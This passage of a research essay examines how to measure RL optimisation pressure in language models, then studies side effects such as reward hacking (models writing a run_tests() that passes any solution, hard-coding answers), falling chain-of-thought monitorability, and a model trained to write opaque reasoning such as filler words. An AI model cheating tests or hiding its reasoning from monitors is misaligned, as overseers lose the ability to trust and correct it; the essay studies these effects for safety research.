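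The second model needed more than seven times as much KL for the same change in average score. The value calculated from the averages can never be higher than the true minimum, but how far it falls below depends on the mix of problems.

Real training produces uneven changes of this kind. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared models before and after RL on the same problems. Problems with the same starting pass rate ended at widely different ones, and these differences appeared in both halves when the researchers split each model's responses in two.

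Performance on some problems also falls while the average improves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models RL as changing the weights of solution strategies that many problems share. It proves that once strategies have specialised, any update that raises the average pass rate must lower the success rate on some problem. The theorem applies to a simplified model, but it gives a plausible reason why an average gain can hide that RL pushed success rates up on some problems and down on others.

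### How many attempts would match the training?

We can also express a gain as an equivalent n, the number of responses we would have to sample from the starting policy for best-of-n to reach the trained policy's average score. With a pass/fail verifier, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one response is correct. The share of problems solved this way is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

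For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to the trained model's pass rate q gives

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

| Pass rate before RL | Pass rate after RL | Minimum KL (nats) | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.90 | 3.42 | 146 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.13 | 10 |

The last two rows show that measures of selection can rank the same two models differently. The model that went from 50% to 99% has the higher minimum KL, but the one that went from 1% to 9.6% has the higher equivalent k. As q approaches 1, equivalent k also grows without limit, whereas the minimum KL approaches ln(1/p).

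The equivalent k can depend heavily on how much the problems vary in difficulty, even when the average pass rates are the same. Suppose the average pass rate is 0.25 before RL and 0.6 after. If all the problems are equally hard, the starting model needs about three attempts per problem to match the trained one. If it solves half of them 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, it needs about 223 attempts per problem.

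The best-known measurements come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the study by Yue, Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier. Qwen and Llama base models overtook their RL-trained versions when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. A base model needs fewer attempts to match the trained model's pass@1 than to reach the point where the two pass@k curves cross, because the trained model also benefits from further attempts.

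Yue and colleagues also defined a sampling efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They treated pass@256 as an approximate upper bound on what RL could achieve, and found the gap remained large for all six RL algorithms they tested.

Later results show that the base model's pass@256 isn't a reliable upper bound. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model trained with RL to write formal specifications for programs. It solved 88.2% of the test problems with eight attempts at each, while the fine-tuned model from which RL started solved 85.7% with 256. The equivalent n for those eight attempts is therefore more than 256, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

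Equivalent k can also miss an improvement. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found one category of agent tasks on which the base model solved 36.3% with a single attempt and the trained model only 33.5%. By this measure, RL had made the model worse. But with 64 attempts each, the trained model solved 81% and the base model 77%.

These results may be consistent, since the tasks and starting models differed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns after training Qwen3-14B on mathematics. On mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The pattern depends on the test as well as on how strongly the model has been trained.

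### Starting pass rates too small to measure

Bits, minimum KL and equivalent k all depend on the starting pass rate p, and are most sensitive to it when p is very small. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its true pass rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If the trained model always solves that problem, the selection is at least 6.4 bits. But it would be about 20 bits if the true starting rate were one in a million, which is also consistent with 256 failures.

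In the *AuXSpec* experiment, this applies to 33 of the 300 test problems, which only the trained model solved within 256 attempts. Leaving them out would discard the problems on which RL may have had the largest effect. Assigning them a pass rate of 1/256 would set an arbitrary limit on that effect, because the limit would change with the number of attempts.

Even when there are some successes, the method of estimation matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, warns against estimating pass@k by drawing exactly k responses and checking whether any passed, because the result varies too much between draws. The better method is to draw n responses, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. The estimate is then

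1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all failures. This makes better use of the sample, but if c is zero, the estimate is still zero for every k up to n.

Lucky guesses can also inflate pass rates. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass rate of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. Guessing therefore doesn't explain those results, but a comparison of very small pass rates would need the same check for both model families.

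### The share of the achievable gain

A researcher could instead measure the fraction of the available improvement that a run has achieved. In the notation of the ScaleRL equation, this is (R_C − R_0)/(A − R_0), the gain so far divided by the gain at the fitted ceiling. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the reward's units.

However, each recipe has its own ceiling. According to Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves for the two batch sizes, the smaller-batch run had made 97% of its eventual gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the larger-batch run had made 66%. The larger-batch run reached 98% at 100,000 GPU-hours. With the starting pass rate of 0.30 assumed earlier, the smaller-batch run's pass rate at 97% is 0.60, and the larger-batch run's at 98% is 0.64. A poor recipe with a low ceiling can therefore show a high percentage simply because it has little left to gain.

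Errors in the fitted ceiling also directly change the share of the achievable gain that a model appears to have made. Cheng, Huang and colleagues derived two ceilings, 0.485 and 0.380, from the same scores on one coding benchmark. A model that went from 0.25 to 0.35 on that benchmark would have made 43% of the achievable gain under the first ceiling and 77% under the second.

### Converting a score into compute

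*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) studies agents that play games and label digits. It proposes a measure called intrinsic performance, which converts a policy's average score into compute. The measure relies on a reference family of models that share a training method and differ only in size and training compute. A policy's intrinsic performance is the least compute any model in that family needs to reach the same average score.

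They introduced intrinsic performance because game scores can be a poor measure of learning. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Progress was much smoother when measured by intrinsic performance, and a simple formula based on model size and the amount of play fitted it well.

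Intrinsic performance can put any policy, including one from an unrelated family, on the reference family's scale. But it estimates how much training the reference family would have needed to reach the same score, which may be very different from how much training the policy had. It always rises with the score, so on any one test it ranks models in the same order as the score does.

The choice of reference family affects the distances between models. Suppose the reference is Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller batch, again assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30. A score of 0.52 converts to about 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.60 to about 15,000, and 0.609 to about 50,000. Raising the score from 0.60 to 0.609 more than triples the GPU-hours, and a score of 0.62 cannot be converted because it is above the reference model's ceiling.

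Hilton and colleagues trained their agents from scratch, so all of the skill came from the training they measured. A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining. If a model scored 0.60 before any RL, its intrinsic performance measured against this reference family would still be 15,000 GPU-hours. Subtracting that starting value helps only if the model improves at the same rate as the reference family. That assumption can be badly wrong, since Llama 4 Scout passed the 8B model's performance with about a sixth of the RL compute.

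Scores from different tasks are also hard to convert to a common scale, because tasks differ in how much compute they need. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on a simple digit-labelling task before it uses compute efficiently. Requirements can differ even between two versions of one game, such as CoinRun, in which an agent either collects a coin or fails. Their fits imply that halving the ratio of failures to successes requires multiplying compute by about 5.7 in the easy version and 4.2 in the hard one.

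Intrinsic performance is also unsuitable for predicting a score from compute, because it is defined in terms of compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point this out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* and instead use Elo ratings, as in chess. They ran every agent on the same test levels, and the agent with the higher score on a level won that level. In StarPilot, each tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating an agent with a tenth of the compute 80% of the time. The ratings don't depend on the reward's units because they use only wins and losses. But they measure an agent's final ability, so for language models they would also include ability gained in pretraining.

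### Training rewards and benchmark scores

For most models, outsiders don't know the reward used in training and have only benchmark scores. These scores can be misleading about what training selected for. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with Qwen's process reward model, the reward rose to 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think that training had failed to optimise anything.

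Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Every answer had the same chance of being rewarded, so training couldn't raise the expected reward, and the minimum KL needed to reach it is zero. A researcher who measured optimisation pressure by the benchmark gain would wrongly infer that the reward had selected strongly for correct answers.

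Even when both families are tested on the same benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks could change which model appears to have gained more, because RL also changes performance on tasks outside the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one improved while the other got worse.

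The estimate also depends on the prompt used to measure the starting policy. With correct rewards, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 78.5% on MATH-500. The minimum-KL formula gives 0.18 nats for these averages. But the starting model already scored 64.4% when its responses had to begin with a sentence about using Python. Measured from that score, the minimum is only 0.05 nats, so changing the starting model's prompt removes almost three quarters of the apparent selection without altering the trained model.

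## When is RL compute still usable, and how can families be compared?

RL compute is still good enough for some purposes. None of the alternatives gives a common scale for unrelated model families either, and RL compute is sometimes the only figure outsiders can estimate.

RL compute can still settle comparisons in which the gap is too large to be explained by errors in estimated utilisation. It also limits how many rollouts a run could have included. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a run of 10²¹ FLOP on an 8-billion-parameter model could generate and train on about 3 million rollouts of 5,000 tokens. That run would probably never sample a cheat that initially occurs in one in a billion rollouts, unless training first made the cheat more common.

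### Compute within a single run

Compute works best as a measure of optimisation pressure within one run, where the model, data and recipe stay the same. In their October 2026 study of Qwen3-14B-Base, Cheng, Huang and colleagues checked whether the unit of compute matters in this case. They fitted log-linear and sigmoid curves to scores against GPU-hours, and then against optimiser steps. Both units gave the same qualitative results, including which run levelled off.

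This wasn't guaranteed, because the model's responses got longer during training and later steps therefore took more GPU-hours. But the two units had a simple relationship:

log(GPU-hours) ≈ a + k × log(steps).

If a score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in GPU-hours, it also rises by a fixed amount, k times as large, with each tenfold increase in steps. The slopes that Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted imply that k was roughly 1.3 to 1.5. Changing the unit therefore stretches the horizontal axis without changing the order of the checkpoints or the general shape of the curve.

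The values of a and k depend on the model's size, the chips, the batch size and how response length changes. If one family's run takes 200 steps and 1,000 GPU-hours, and another's takes 300 steps and 600 GPU-hours, the first has more RL measured in GPU-hours but less measured in steps.

Extrapolation within a run also has limits. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' extended runs, predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics, and averages over several benchmarks were more predictable than individual scores. Their theory gives one reason to be cautious about longer extrapolations, because in a simplified model where RL mainly changes how often the policy picks a valid strategy, both curves are approximations that hold over a limited range of training.

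### Monitorability during RL

A researcher can study a side effect of RL by measuring it at successive checkpoints of one run. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, did this with early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, monitored each checkpoint and tried to predict properties of its behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on an impossible coding task. The score was essentially the one Xiong and colleagues used, the product of two accuracy rates, so random guessing would score 0.25.

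Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed fairly steady, except for a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the length of the model's reasoning. During the o3 run, scores fell on three simple tests. In two of them, the model had probably become harder to monitor because it reasoned for less time. The third tested whether the model would deliberately underperform, but it had almost stopped doing so, and the score was mostly noise.

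Guan and colleagues conclude that RL at this scale didn't meaningfully reduce monitorability, but they stress that they studied only two runs. OpenAI also warns that much larger runs could reduce it. This caution seems right, particularly because both runs came from one company.

The link with reasoning length complicates comparisons between families, because length can change without any RL. Users of many reasoning models can choose a higher reasoning effort, which makes the model write more before answering. Guan and colleagues found that this generally raised monitorability. One trained model can therefore have several monitorability scores but only one value for RL compute. A fall in monitorability between successive releases would also be hard to attribute to RL, because the pretraining, fine-tuning data, reward and usual response length may all have changed.

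OpenAI controlled for some of these differences in another experiment. It pretrained models of different sizes, spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then trained each one with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. At similar capability, a smaller model with high reasoning effort was generally easier to monitor than a larger one with low effort. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance.

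Guan and colleagues also changed the reward while keeping the rest of a standard RL set-up. They used models the size of o4-mini and rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because it wrote much less. Later, its reasoning sometimes consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". A second model lost reward for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking, and its monitorability fell on only one of 13 evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because those topics rarely came up in training. The runs were exploratory, but they show that changing the reward can affect monitorability much more than the two ordinary runs did.

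### A tenfold fall in control over reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a different measure, controllability. This is the share of attempts in which a model follows an instruction about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also struggle to hide bad intentions from a monitor.

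Controllability fell more than tenfold during the RL training of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. All the checkpoints came from one run, so differences in pretraining can't explain the fall. But the fall doesn't mean the model became ten times easier to monitor, and OpenAI notes that monitorability can get worse for other reasons even when controllability is low.

The model may also have become worse at following instructions in general. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' study, mathematics RL lowered Qwen3-14B's score on an instruction-following test from 66.2% to 59.6%. A similar fall would be far too small to explain the OLMo result, but testing whether OLMo's final answers follow the same instructions at each checkpoint would show how much of the change was specific to its reasoning.

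### Why some families write more readable reasoning

Comparisons of finished models are much harder to interpret. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Claude models were an exception to the pattern of illegible reasoning after RL. If Anthropic had used less RL than other developers, that might explain the difference, but there are several other possibilities:

- **Pressure on the reasoning text:** Anthropic may have rewarded readable reasoning, either deliberately or by accident.
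- **Starting policy:** A model fine-tuned on clear reasoning may keep that style during RL.
- **Length limits:** A model that has to fit its reasoning into fewer tokens has an incentive to compress it.
- **Training after RL:** Safety training can change the reasoning text after the main RL stage has ended.
- **Software:** The attempts to reproduce the R1 result through another provider suggest that the hosting set-up may affect legibility.

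Accurate RL compute figures for every model wouldn't let us distinguish between these explanations. Whether Claude had twice as much RL as R1 or half as much, readable starting data or a reward for clear writing could still account for its legibility.

The same difficulty arises when comparing models from one developer. Newer Claude models have lower controllability than older ones. In the discussion of *reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, a commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors offers two hypotheses. The newer models may have had more steps of RL with verifiable rewards, or Anthropic may have put pressure on the reasoning of earlier models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not of later ones. An RL compute figure would help test the first hypothesis but couldn't rule out the second.

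Readable reasoning isn't necessarily easy to monitor either. Guan and colleagues compared several families on tests without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest monitorability when the monitor was given only the chain of thought, but it did relatively well when the monitor was given only its actions and answers. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models.

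The comparison also included DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the distilled model with no RL of its own. For a given length of reasoning, it was about as monitorable as o3. On a plot of monitorability against each model's own RL compute, the two models would be at similar heights but at opposite ends of the horizontal axis.

### Predicting when reward hacking begins

If compute isn't enough to predict a side effect, one could try using the details of the recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses them to predict reward hacking in coding tasks. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contain a hack.

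The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In the main environment, the prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will check the model's solution, but doesn't include the function's code. The model can write its own version that accepts any solution. In the other environment, the model can hard-code answers to the examples in the prompt.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the course of an RL run without training the model:

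1. It starts from each problem's probabilities of a correct solution, a hack or some other response, which the researchers estimate by sampling the model before RL.
2. For each training step, it selects the problems that the recipe would use and draws simulated responses from those probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not used in that step.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the end of the run.

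In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β.

The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the β term adds new ones. Both depend on the simulated responses, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns these effects from a few real reference runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe, then predicted the onset of hacking for eight recipes on the 4B model, which they had trained ten times with each recipe. They compared these predictions with a simple baseline that used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in the other five.

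| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Onset varies so much between repeated runs that SimHack predicted the median onset better than five real runs did. SimHack's average error of 11.3% is slightly too favourable, though, because it includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Both methods had zero error on that recipe, probably because hacking never became dominant and the onset defaulted to the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

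Initial hacking rates alone didn't reliably predict onset, since a model that hacked more often before RL could take longer to reach the 50% threshold. The order of the problems also had a large effect. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orderings, and in real training onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. Reordering the same problems needn't change the compute used per step much, so total compute would reflect little of this effect.

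With more rollouts per problem, hacking tended to begin after fewer training steps. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem generates four times as many rollouts as a step with 16, so hacking begins after fewer total rollouts only if it starts in less than a quarter as many steps. Whether more rollouts per problem make hacking start earlier can therefore depend on whether one counts steps or total rollouts.

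SimHack can take little compute when a developer wants to test many recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for an average run of the 4B model. However, the researchers sampled the model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems before RL. That is about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as an average 4B run generates at the default batch size. They need to do this sampling only once per starting model.

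These results show that predictions can transfer from a small model to a larger one, and to different learning rates, group sizes and problem orders. Both models were Qwen3, so transfer between families wasn't tested. Different families may well need different values of α and β, given that Llama3.1-8B hardly learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* while some Qwen models cheated almost constantly. SimHack also learns separate parameters for each problem, so it can't predict results for problems that weren't in the reference runs.

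### A procedure for comparing two families

Training two families on the same data with the same recipe is a good start to comparing them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL for 200 steps on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
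| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| WildJailbreak (refusing disguised harmful requests) | 29.4% → 21.0% | 27.3% → 25.6% |

Qwen's refusal score fell by 8.4 points and Gemma's by 1.7, so Qwen lost about five times as much per RL step. But Qwen also gained about six times as much on MATH500. The two models therefore lost a similar number of refusal points for each point gained on MATH500, although Gemma's changes are small enough that noise could affect this comparison considerably. The models also differed in their earlier training, since Qwen started as a base model and Gemma had already been instruction-tuned.

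Scores alone may also not show what changed. In one ToolUse example, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, but then invented further interaction and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. The model still chose the right tool but no longer stopped at the right point.

A more informative comparison would combine several of these designs:

1. Choose the behaviour of interest and test it directly, with the same prompts and settings for both families.
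2. Test checkpoints from each family's RL run, including the starting policy.
3. If the weights are open, train each starting policy with each family's reward, using one recipe and several random seeds.
4. Report compute, rollouts, KL divergence, reward gained and response length alongside the behaviour.

Alder and Birch are two invented model families. Alder's RL run took 20,000 GPU-hours and Birch's took 5,000. On coding tasks with editable tests, the finished Alder model cheats in 12% of rollouts and the finished Birch model in 30%. The checkpoints don't support the conclusion that more RL makes models cheat less, though someone who plotted only these figures might draw it.

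| Share of RL run completed | Alder's cheating rate | Birch's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 24% |
| 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 8% | 27% |
| 100% | 12% | 30% |

Cheating rose during both runs. Birch ended with the higher rate because it already cheated often before RL, perhaps because its fine-tuning data included another model's cheats.

The checkpoints don't show whether Alder's larger rise came from its starting policy, its reward or its recipe. To find out, a researcher trains both starting policies with both rewards for 500 steps, using the same recipe each time. The average cheating rates over several seeds are:

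| Starting policy | Before RL | After RL with Alder's reward | After RL with Birch's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Birch | 24% | 50% | 28% |

Alder's reward encourages cheating more than Birch's from either starting policy. That conclusion doesn't depend on finding a common scale for optimisation pressure.

It's less clear which starting policy is more susceptible. With Alder's reward, Birch's cheating rate rises by 26 percentage points and Alder's by 8, but Alder's odds of cheating rise 5.4-fold and Birch's 3.2-fold. The researcher should report both results, because neither measure is obviously correct.

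The other measures of the original runs also disagree:

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute (GPU-hours) | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Rollouts | 1 million | 2 million |
| KL from the starting policy, on shared prompts (nats per response) | 12 | 20 |
| Pass rate under the family's own tests | 60% → 70% | 30% → 60% |

Alder used more compute, but Birch generated more rollouts, moved further from its starting policy and gained more reward. The two gains in pass rate aren't directly comparable, because each family has its own tests and cheating can count as a pass. Combining these rows into a single pressure score would require weights that nobody knows how to choose.

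If the researcher also wants to compare monitorability, the metric has to account for the different cheating rates. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheats and clears 90% of honest rollouts in both families. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the share of cheats caught, would be 0.68 for Alder and 0.84 for Birch, only because Birch cheats more often. Guan and colleagues' score would be 0.81 for both.

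If Alder and Birch were closed models, outsiders could measure only their final cheating rates, 12% and 30%. Their developers could publish the rates for earlier checkpoints without releasing any weights. Those rates would be much more useful than the GPU-hour totals for judging whether RL had made each model cheat more.
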